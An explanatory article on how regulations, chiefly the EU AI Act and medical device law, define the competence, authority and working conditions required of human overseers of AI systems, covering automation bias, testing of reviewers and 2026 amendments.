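# How regulations define the competence a human overseer of AI must have

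## What rules can ask of a human overseer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by a person who can correct, override or stop it. Laws and official guidelines in many countries make it a condition for using AI in decisions about credit, medical treatment, employment or welfare benefits. A prominent example is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Its main safety duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used in listed fields such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products. The provider, the organisation that develops such a system and supplies it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign people to oversee it. Rules that require human overseers usually also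 require them to be competent in some way.

Competence is harder to define for a human overseer of AI than for most jobs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the same operator to check the machine. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, repeats her conclusion in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." Bainbridge thought the operator could still judge, at a more general level, whether the machine's decisions were acceptable. A rule that requires a competent overseer has to describe that ability, which varies with the job.

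### Kinds of overseer

A reviewer of single decisions approves or rejects a system's outputs one at a time, like a loan officer who must confirm each refusal before it goes out. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation that wants to stay outside the restriction needs such a reviewer. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns against "fabricating human involvement" for this purpose and says the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision". Review that has no real influence on the decision is called nominal review. Article 14(5) of the AI Act, which the Council of Europe reproduces, sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Deployers may not act on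 a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in police, migration, border and asylum work where the law considers the second check disproportionate.

An operator watches a running system and steps in when something goes wrong. German law calls the person who does this for driverless vehicles a technical supervisor. JD Supra, a legal commentary site, describes the supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the driving function during operation.

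Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish reviewers from operators by their causal role. A reviewer's contribution is needed for any decision to come out, whereas an operator can prevent or change outputs that the system produces by default. The roles can differ by as little as whether the system waits for someone's approval or gives them a few seconds to veto. But the difference matters for what a rule should demand, because a reviewer who does nothing causes a delay, whereas an operator who does nothing lets the error through. Sustained attention therefore matters more in the operator's job. Timing matters too, since someone who reads the logs once a week can improve later decisions but not those already in force.

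A clinician who uses a recommendation is in a different position from other overseers because the decision was already the clinician's to make. In Baum and Laux's example of breast screening, the system flags likely abnormalities, and the radiologist studies the image, considers the patient's history and decides on follow-up. The radiologist can form a view without the system. But a surgeon who sees the patient's internal structures through a 3D overlay has to rely on that overlay to form a judgement, and so is a weak check on whether it is wrong.

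Some specialists validate models and never see individual cases. They check whether a model is soundly built and performs as intended, often before anyone uses it. The AI Act's duty of oversight concerns the period of use, so a validator is not an overseer under the Act. Bank regulators nevertheless want validators to have qualities very similar to an overseer's: expertise, independence and enough standing to get a model changed.

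One person can hold two of these jobs, and the jobs can conflict. For example, a personnel manager who uses a ranking system to pick candidates, and must also monitor it for unfairness, may find that the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

### The elements of competence

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, has separate headings for expertise, training, authorisation and time for review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for describing oversight arrangements, describes overseers in terms of their abilities, authority and responsibility. Five elements recur in these sources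 under different labels.

Knowledge of the subject is what a radiologist knows about scans or a credit officer knows about lending. Knowledge of the system means understanding what this particular tool can do, where it fails and what its scores mean, and a radiologist with thirty years' experience may have none of it. Training is a way of acquiring knowledge, but people can be trained without gaining knowledge, or gain it without training. The EDPS briefing gives a fairly full list of what training should cover: how the system works, a sample of cases it got wrong, how to reject an output, how to take back control, and the purpose of the review, including which kind of error is worse. (Blocking an honest payment annoys a bank's customer, whereas missing a cancer may lead to a patient's death.) Authority is the recognised power to reject, change or stop what the system does, and the overseer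 must be able to use it in practice. The EDPS checklist therefore includes both a task description that mentions overriding and a way to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. Time and support cover the rest of the working conditions, such as a maximum workload per shift and freedom from other tasks during review.

A human overseer can accurately be called trained, experienced or in charge of the decision and still be unable to do the job. Suppose a benefits agency runs a system that flags claims as possible fraud, and a caseworker must confirm each flag before the agency stops the payments. She knows benefits law after applying it for fifteen years, but her screen shows only a risk score, and she cannot tell whether it reflects an undeclared job or a misspelt address. The agency sends her on a course, where she learns that the system often misreads irregular income. However, her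 manager must countersign every flag she clears, and he makes it clear that he is reluctant to do so. The agency then abolishes the countersignature but gives her 120 flags a day, which leaves about four minutes for each, too little to review them properly.

Agencies have run into most of these problems. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) recounts that tax officials in the Netherlands had to review by hand the childcare benefit claims that a risk model had flagged, but received no information on why the model had given a high score. The tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm assigned a profile to each job seeker in Poland, and advisers at job centres could override it. According to the EDPS briefing, the advisers had too many clients and too little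 training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

None of the five elements quite captures what was missing in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare records from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. The staff had, at least in theory, the power and the understanding to override its debt notices, but their targets rewarded the number of notices, and many went out without proper review.

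### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) includes motive in its account of effective oversight. The researchers, who come from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, start from the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

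Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its advice. The overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button is broken or if nobody in the office acts on objections. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the decision situation: what the system is doing, what might go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.

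Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can destroy self-control, and so can tedium, if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, which means wanting to reduce risks while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others. A racist in charge of an admissions system could have all the power and knowledge the job requires, but would use them to mark down applicants of colour.

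On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, and an overseer is effective when she has both moral responsibility and fitting intentions. A caseworker who sees only a bare score is therefore not morally responsible for confirming a wrong flag, whatever her job description.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the four conditions. They take a competent person to be one who knows what to do and is able to do it. Such a person is more likely to gain and keep epistemic access and self-control, but may still be given a stop button that is disconnected or a performance target that rewards poor oversight. A rule that secures competent overseers therefore achieves only part of its purpose.

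Sterz and colleagues compare their four conditions with the AI Act and find causal power and epistemic access well represented, and self-control implied by the overseer's freedom to disregard an output. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, because the law regulates conduct, not motives. Job design may be more promising here, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. The EDPS adopted the four conditions in its 2025 briefing but replaced self-control, which for Sterz and colleagues includes staying attentive, with "agency", the ability to override when appropriate. The definition therefore no longer covers boredom, though the briefing deals with it elsewhere.

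This work is conceptual, and the researchers acknowledge its limits. "Sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions are deliberately vague because a welding robot and a credit model call for different amounts of each, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given case. An inspector could use the four conditions to decide what to examine, but they don't set a threshold for passing.

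### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act names this bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). The Act mentions no other cognitive bias, although overseers are surely prone to others.

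Psychologists treat over-reliance on automated systems mainly as a problem of attention. When a system is nearly always right, people reasonably direct their effort elsewhere, and for a long time nothing bad happens. Researchers call the resulting habit "learned carelessness". The order in which people see information also matters. A caseworker who reads "high risk" before she opens the file will tend to notice the facts that support that rating. Workload, fatigue, screen layout and the overseer's accountability for the result also have an effect, and the deployer controls many of these. Experiments with experienced radiologists have shown that expertise does not reliably prevent over-reliance.

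An outside observer can easily confuse automation bias with other problems. A caseworker who confirms a wrong flag may have ignored a payslip in the file because of automation bias. She may also have lacked information because she had no payslip to check, or have seen the error but lacked the authority to reject the flag without fearing her manager. In each case, the record shows only a confirmed flag. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a single decision will rarely prove bias and that courts will have to rely on expert testimony about the conditions of review, for example about time stamps that show how long each decision took.

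They also warn of overcorrection, in which people discount correct outputs because they have learned to distrust the machine. Assessing an overseer therefore requires both the hit rate (the share of wrong outputs the overseer rejects) and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs rejected).

### Ways of specifying competence

Legislators can write a competence requirement for overseers in several ways. In the table below, only the wording of the general standard comes from an actual law; the others are illustrations.

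| Form of the requirement | Possible wording | What an inspector examines |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | "necessary competence, training and authority" | Whatever evidence the organisation offers |
| Professional licence | "a registered physician" | The professional register |
| Training hours | "at least eight hours a year" | Attendance records |
| Examination | "a pass in an approved test" | The certificate, and perhaps the test |
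| Measured performance | "rejects at least 80% of planted errors" | Results on cases with known answers |

The AI Act relies on a general standard, which the amendments of July 2026 did not change. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* has the same wording. A general standard fits any system, but whoever enforces it must decide what counts as competent. A licence shows that its holder knows the subject, but the holder may have earned it long before the system existed. Training hours measure how much teaching a person received. An examination is a better measure of competence because it shows what a candidate knew on the day, but a software update can make that knowledge obsolete. The EDPS checklist mentions this risk for training in general.

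Security screening already measures performance. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS briefing recommends as a model, inserts fictional threat items into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners which they caught and which they missed. This kind of test measures the combined effect of knowledge, attention and interface quality, but it does not measure authority, since an overseer might catch every planted error and still lack the power to overturn a real one.

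Rules may also require evidence about the person that has little to do with AI. Germany's ordinance on driverless vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), requires a vehicle's keeper who applies for approval of an operating area to declare that the personnel conditions are met. The keeper must also file the technical supervisor's certificate of good conduct and extracts from the registers of driving licences and driver fitness.

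### Testable requirements, record checks and performance tests

A requirement is testable if two inspectors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. "At least eight hours of training" is clearly testable. A compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes one question on whether overseers are "adequately trained" to recognise the system's risks and another on what level of AI literacy they require. AI literacy is the Act's term for the skills and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way. Two inspectors could review the same slides and attendance sheet and disagree about whether the training was adequate, without either being wrong.

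A competence requirement can be testable without being useful, depending on what the test examines. A record check covers certificates, training hours and job descriptions, while a performance test measures whether the overseer detects the system's errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for failed oversight, starts from the observation that outsiders can see procedure, such as whether someone received training, but that "procedure is a poor proxy" for effective oversight. The EDPS checklist includes both kinds of check. One box is for keeping an up-to-date competency matrix, and another is for injecting anomalies into the work and documenting how accurately and how fast operators respond. Neither is binding, because the EDPS expressly says that the checklist is not a formal compliance tool.

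Performance tests need cases with agreed answers, and these are not always available. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers selection fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails its provider's standard. A deployer might still consider such a small difference among twenty people fair, and EU discrimination law is not based on the provider's threshold. An overseer who accepts the shortlist has therefore missed an error under the provider's standard, but the same decision is defensible under another standard.

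Agreement rates are easy to collect, but they don't show on their own whether overseers catch a system's errors. An external audit of VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If the system is right 95% of the time, officers may have followed every correct recommendation and rejected every wrong one. If it is right 80% of the time, they accepted at least three-quarters of its errors.

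## What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act places oversight duties on the provider and the deployer, but none on the overseers themselves. The provider and deployer may have little contact. For example, a software company can sell a tool for ranking job applicants to hundreds of employers without meeting the personnel managers who check the rankings. These managers depend largely on the company for information about the tool, but only their employer can give them the time to check a ranking and the authority to reject it.

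### From provider to deployer

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider can build an oversight measure into the system, such as a lock that holds back every rejection letter until someone confirms it. It can also choose a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a weekly review of a sample of rejected applicants. In either case, the provider must choose the measure before the system goes on sale or into use, and the measure must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

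Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe these measures to the deployer, including any technical aids for interpreting outputs. The instructions must also state how accurate the system was in testing, which known circumstances could change that accuracy, and which foreseeable uses could endanger people's safety or rights. Providers must report how the system performs on particular groups only "when appropriate", and must describe its ability to explain an output only "where applicable". A manager who wants to know whether the ranking tool does worse on applicants with foreign diplomas may therefore find nothing about it in the instructions, and the provider may have a defensible reason for leaving it out.

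Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, and Article 26(2) obliges it to assign competent overseers. Article 26(3) lets the deployer organise its own resources when it implements the measures the provider has indicated. Together, these paragraphs give providers more influence over competence than Article 26(2) alone suggests. If the instructions for a credit-scoring tool call for reviewers who have taken the provider's two-day course, a bank that skips the course is arguably in breach of Article 26(1), however able its staff are. But Article 13 doesn't oblige providers to name a qualification, and a provider that hopes to sell widely has a commercial reason not to. If the provider names none, the deployer has to work out for itself what its overseers need.

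### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) comes closest to describing a competent overseer. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces it in a marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers must supply the system so that the people who oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. This sets a requirement for the product and doesn't test the person. With that qualification, a simple tool may need to support fewer of the five than a complex one.

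Point (a) is to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. Because only "relevant" capacities and limitations are covered, overseers don't have to know how the model computes its results. The benefits caseworker who confirms fraud flags would need to know that the system often misreads irregular income, but not the statistics behind it. Monitoring may be harder for her, because a wrong flag looks much like any other flag, and only someone who sees the totals will notice if flags from a single district suddenly double.

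Point (b) is to remain aware of automation bias, in particular where the system informs or recommends decisions that people take.

Point (c) is to interpret the output correctly with the tools available. A fraud score of 80 could mean that 80% of similar claims turned out to be fraudulent, or that the claim looks more suspicious than 80% of all claims. If fraud is rare, most claims that score 80 in the second sense are honest.

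Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal matters when the system acts before the overseer does, for instance by suspending a payment that someone must then restore. Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene or to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The safe state matters because cutting the power to a system that regulates a water supply could do more damage than the original fault.

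A provider can supply only the technical means to override or stop the system. If the caseworker's manager must countersign every flag she clears, her employer has not given her authority, even if the button works and the provider has complied in full.

### What the automation bias clause can demand

The clause on automation bias has been in the text since the Commission's first draft of April 2021. Laux and Ruschemeier searched the legislative history for the reason it was included and found little. The European Parliament had warned, citing experiments, that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement and lose chances to practise their skills. The recitals of the final Act, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, no longer mention this.

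The easiest way to comply would be to warn users in the manual that they may rely on the system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will stop there. Such a provider could reasonably argue that the Act requires it only to "enable" awareness, and that whether a tired reviewer is actually aware of the risk depends on her and on her employer, over whom the provider has no control.

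Laux and Ruschemeier reject this defence because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They argue that this requirement loses its meaning if nobody assesses whether a warning made anyone more aware. They also argue that awareness is meant to reduce the bias, so if awareness alone does not reduce it, providers must adopt proportionate measures that research has shown to work.

The first step of this argument is stronger than the second. A warning that demonstrably changes nothing is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of preventing or minimising risk, although a provider could reply that Article 14(1) requires only that people "can" oversee the system effectively, not that they do. The further duty to reduce the bias itself has less support in the wording, which mentions only awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge this difficulty and criticise the clause because its literal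 text leaves out measures such as a lighter caseload, which may well reduce over-reliance without making anyone more aware of it.

Deployers control caseloads and many other causes of automation bias, yet the clause binds only providers. To close the gap, Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that the "necessary" competence, training and support include whatever overseers need to remain aware of the bias. Deployers would then be responsible for the causes they control. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this reading at least possible and, in their view, plausible. If courts accept it, an agency that gives a caseworker 120 flags a day may be breaking the law.

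Providers might borrow measures from efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in American courts, such as on-screen reminders of fallibility, a slower pace, simpler tasks and a record of decisions that could reveal a pattern. It is uncertain how well these would transfer, because automation bias is mainly a problem of attention rather than social prejudice. The clause on automation bias may also encourage poor design. It covers only excessive trust, so a provider could try to satisfy it by making its system express doubt about every output, and the deployer would be worse off when overseers reject good ones.

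Complying with these articles does not ensure that an organisation also complies with data protection law. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, which concerned a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice considered how decisively a score shaped the lender's final decision, even where a person at the lender had real power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank can satisfy Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) and still make automated decisions that the General Data Protection Regulation restricts.

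### What "necessary competence" leaves open

Article 3 of the Act defines seventy terms, but not competence, training, authority, support or human oversight. The meaning of "necessary" competence therefore depends mostly on what the competence is necessary for, and the best available answer is the five abilities in Article 14(4). On this reading, an overseer is competent if she can in fact do what the provider has made it possible for her to do.

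The recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, add a little detail. Recital 91 includes "an adequate level of AI literacy" in the competence that a deployer's overseers should have. Under Recital 73, the provider's oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. It also calls for mechanisms that help an overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. Neither recital sets a minimum for training or knowledge.

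The Act therefore doesn't specify a qualification, a minimum number of training hours, an interval for refresher courses, a maximum caseload or an acceptable rate of missed errors. Article 26 doesn't prohibit a deployer from giving one person ten systems to watch. It also doesn't require the deployer to record why it considered someone competent, although the deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. "Support" is perhaps the most useful of the undefined words, because it can cover time, staffing and access to technical help.

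A law that covers exam supervision, asylum claims and power grids has to be somewhat vague, but this makes the duty hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require human involvement in AI-driven decisions, in less specific terms than the Act does.

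### Two reviewers for biometric identification

Article 14(5), the two-person rule for remote biometric identification, requires the people who confirm a match to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". The rule covers identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. It doesn't cover a phone or passport gate that checks whether someone is who they claim to be. A false match may lead to the arrest or exclusion of someone unconnected to the case. According to recital 73, the rule is stricter because such errors are serious.

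The requirement can be modest in practice. Under the recital, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person who operates the system. It can be enough for the system to record their separate verifications automatically. Article 12(3) requires these systems to log who took part, the period of use, the database searched and the input that produced the match.

An inspector can thus check in minutes whether two people confirmed each match, but it is much harder to tell whether they did so independently. A second reviewer who sees a colleague's confirmation in the file may check that judgement instead of comparing the two faces, and the log would look the same. The Act also leaves competence undefined here, as it does in Article 26(2), although people differ greatly in how well they match unfamiliar faces and tests of this skill exist.

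The exception that EU or national law can make for police, migration, border and asylum work is broad, because it covers the public authorities with the most obvious uses for remote identification. A shop or stadium, if data protection law allows it to use such a system at all, has no comparable exception. The exception removes only the second verification, so a police force still needs a system that people can oversee and a competent person to oversee it. Articles 5 and 26(10) also forbid law enforcement decisions with adverse legal effects that are based solely on the output of such a system. These decisions therefore need some basis besides the match, but the articles do not define the competence of the person who weighs it.

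### The old and the new Article 4

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers all AI systems and all staff who deal with them, not only overseers. It has applied since February 2025, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced its original wording on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows both versions, and the table below compares them phrase by phrase.

| Element | Old Article 4 | New Article 4 |
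|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers | Unchanged |
| What they must do | "take measures to ensure" | "take measures to support" |
| How hard they must try | "to their best extent" | No equivalent |
| What they must aim for | "a sufficient level of AI literacy" | "the development of AI literacy" |
| Whose literacy | Staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf | Unchanged |
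| What they must consider | Existing knowledge, experience, education and training; the context of use; the people affected | Unchanged |
| Limit on the duty | None | No need "to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" |
| Public support | None | The Commission and Member States must assist; the Commission must publish practical examples; the European AI Board must adopt recommendations |

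The old version required employers only to try, because "to their best extent" softened "ensure". An inspector could ask what level of literacy was sufficient for a given job and whether the employer had done its best to reach it. The amendment removed that target, so the inspector can now ask only whether the employer took measures that support learning. An employer that does nothing is still in breach, but one whose staff start with almost no understanding of AI and finish with slightly more has probably complied.

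The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 8 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. They add that literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and sanctions. Digital Watch reports in *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* that the Commission's November 2025 proposal would have gone further and replaced the mandatory duty on organisations. The final text keeps the duty in a weaker form.

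The amendment did not change Article 26(2), so a deployer of a high-risk system must still assign overseers with the necessary competence, even though Article 4 does not require it to guarantee any individual's level of AI literacy. Read closely, the two provisions are compatible, because the disclaimer in Article 4 begins with "This obligation" and so limits only Article 4. Article 26(2) is also the more specific rule, covering a few people in a demanding role. A hospital or bank can teach its general staff the basics without promising any result, but it must still make sure that the person who oversees a high-risk system is competent to do so.

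Article 4 and Article 26(2) fit together less well in light of recital 91. The recital makes an "adequate" level of AI literacy part of an overseer's competence, but the amendment to Article 4 has just deleted the Act's only binding reference to a level. An employer could argue that if the Act requires no specific level of anyone, an overseer can't fall short of one. The argument is weak, because amending the general rule in Article 4 doesn't change the specific rule in Article 26(2), but it will appeal to companies that have a single training programme for everybody. Attendance at a general AI course may be good evidence under Article 4, but it is poor evidence under Article 26(2), which concerns a particular person's ability to oversee a particular system.

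### A duty of effort or of result

Article 26(2) does not state whether it creates a duty of effort or a duty of result, a distinction that lawyers in continental Europe draw. A doctor must treat a patient with proper care but doesn't promise a cure, whereas a carrier who loses a parcel has broken the contract however hard he tried. An employer who sends a manager on an excellent course from which she learns nothing may have met a duty of effort, but not a duty of result.

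The wording favours reading this as a duty to achieve a result. Deployers must assign oversight to people who "have" the necessary competence, with no qualifying phrase. The legislators included such phrases elsewhere. The old Article 4 had "to their best extent", Article 14(4) has "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 26(1) asks for "appropriate technical and organisational measures". On this view, the employer is in breach because the manager is not competent, regardless of what the course cost.

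Several considerations weigh against a strict duty of result. A deployer can't observe competence directly and has to infer it from qualifications, tests and past work. It also depends on the provider for most of what its overseers know about the system, so a strict duty would put it in breach because of a defect in the provider's manual. The word "necessary" is also flexible enough for a court to ask what a careful organisation of that size would have done.

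Laux and Ruschemeier do not discuss Article 26(2) in exactly these terms, but their insistence on effectiveness puts them closer to judging oversight by its results. They suggest that automation bias could be evidence that a provider or deployer had failed in its duty. Not every missed error is a breach, because Article 26(2) requires a competent person, and competent people overlook things. But a long run of missed errors would be good evidence that the person lacked competence, time or authority.

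The most defensible reading therefore seems to be that Article 26(2) imposes a duty of result for the overseer's competence, but not for each decision the overseer makes. On this reading, a deployer whose overseer is not competent is in breach even if it tried to comply. Its efforts would still count when an authority sets the fine, because Article 99(7) requires the authority to consider the technical and organisational measures the offender had taken. Courts have not yet ruled on any of this, and they will have no breach of Article 26(2) to judge until the article applies.

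### Dates, exemptions and fines

The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 to postpone them, by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Articles 13, 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, credit and biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, to AI in products under EU safety legislation, including many medical devices. The legislators attribute the postponement to delays in technical standards, guidance and the setting up of national authorities (recital 40 of the amending regulation).

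The weakened Article 4 is the only one of these provisions that applies so far. An employer that puts an untrained manager in charge of a hiring system in December 2026 may be breaching Article 4, but it cannot yet breach Article 26(2).

Some overseers will remain outside the rules for much longer. A grace period in Article 111(2) exempts systems that were on the market before the relevant date, as long as their design does not change significantly. Under Recital 39, the grace period covers the whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before that date can go on selling identical units without additional obligations. A company that buys such a system in 2029 could therefore have no duty under the Act to assign a competent overseer. For systems intended for public authorities, the 2024 text set a compliance deadline of August 2030.

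Providers can also judge for themselves that a system in a listed field poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports an assessment that a person has already completed. Articles 14 and 26 then do not apply. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a supporting tool too, and that no authority reviews the provider's judgment in advance. Human involvement alone does not qualify a system for this exemption. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat it as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose or field of use.

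For machinery, the 2026 amendment separates the provider's duty from the deployer's. It removes AI-enabled machines from the direct reach of most of the Act and tells the Commission to write corresponding requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The list of provisions to carry over includes the design requirements, and with them Article 14, but not Article 26. A factory may thus get a robot that people can oversee effectively, without a matching duty under the AI Act to assign someone competent to oversee it. (Workplace safety law may of course require training on other grounds.)

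Under Article 99(4), a provider or deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or, if it is a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two. Each Member State decides how far it will fine its own public authorities, so a benefits agency may face no fine. Article 99(4) does not list Article 4, so national law determines any penalty for neglecting AI literacy.

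### Guidelines and the draft European standard

The Commission has so far concentrated on which systems are high-risk. It released draft guidelines on this on 19 May 2026, "after various delays", as Duball writes in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version. In the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. Those further guidelines could explain "necessary competence". None of the guidelines will be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

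Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), issued a guide to human oversight in December 2025 as practical advice until the European standards are ready. The guide refers to a draft standard that at the time covered logging, transparency and human oversight together.

Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the English text in August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and listed it as open for public comment until 7 October. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has separate clauses on reaction time, overloaded overseers, and cases where no human could intervene fast enough. It also has a clause each on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and one on bringing the system to a safe state.

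One clause of the draft concerns awareness of automation bias, and another concerns testing for it. Laux and Ruschemeier had proposed that the standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. They had also called empirical testing of each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubted that standards bodies would prescribe anything so costly. The testing clause at least makes it harder for a provider to argue that a warning in the manual is enough. The draft also covers training material for overseers and, for biometric identification, the independence and competency of reviewers.

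Even a finished standard would do more for providers than for deployers. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one gains a legal presumption of compliance once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Under Article 40, the presumption covers the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the intended readers are primarily organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. An employer can use the standard's training material and tests, but following the standard will not create a presumption that the employer's overseers are competent.

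## What medical device rules require of clinical users

Medical device law, like the draft European standard on human oversight, mainly concerns manufacturers. A manufacturer must specify who will use its device and show that such people can operate it safely. The authority that licenses a doctor and the hospital that employs her decide whether she is fit to use it. This division of labour is much older than medical AI. The overseer of an AI tool has to recognise when that particular tool is wrong, but neither the device regulator nor the licensing authority normally checks whether she can.

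### Device regulation and professional licensing

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a user as any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device, but it places few duties on them. Article 1(15) lets member states decide which professionals may use certain devices. Germany's ordinance on operators of medical devices, for example, has long restricted the use of devices to people with the necessary training or knowledge and experience. This requirement resembles Article 26(2) of the AI Act, and compliance is about as hard to check.

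In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, can restrict a device's use to people with specific training or experience, but only if it determines that safe and effective use requires this. States license physicians, usually to practise medicine as a whole. A physician's licence and device law therefore usually allow her to treat a patient with the help of a diagnostic tool she has never used before, although her hospital may have stricter rules.

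Manufacturers have some influence over users' qualifications because Annex I of the EU regulation requires the instructions for use to state any special training or particular qualifications that users need. This requirement is more explicit than Article 13 of the AI Act, but the manufacturer still decides, subject to review, whether users need any.

### From user profile to summative test

Manufacturers use usability engineering, which the FDA also calls human factors engineering, to show that people can operate a device safely. Many follow the international standard IEC 62366-1. The steps are roughly the same in the United States and Europe. Software that marks suspected tumours on chest scans can illustrate them.

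The manufacturer first describes the intended users, the place of use and the purpose. Section 5 of Annex I requires the manufacturer to consider users' technical knowledge, experience, education and training. The user profile for the chest software might treat radiologists in a quiet reading room and emergency physicians who look at scans at night as separate groups, because the emergency physicians have less practice in reading scans and are interrupted more often.

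The manufacturer then works out what users do with the device and what could go wrong. In its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, the FDA defines a critical task as one that would or could cause serious harm if performed wrongly or not at all. Suppose the chest software shows an unmarked image both when it finds nothing and when it fails to process the scan. Telling the two apart is a critical task, because a physician who confuses them may send home a patient whose scan the software never analysed.

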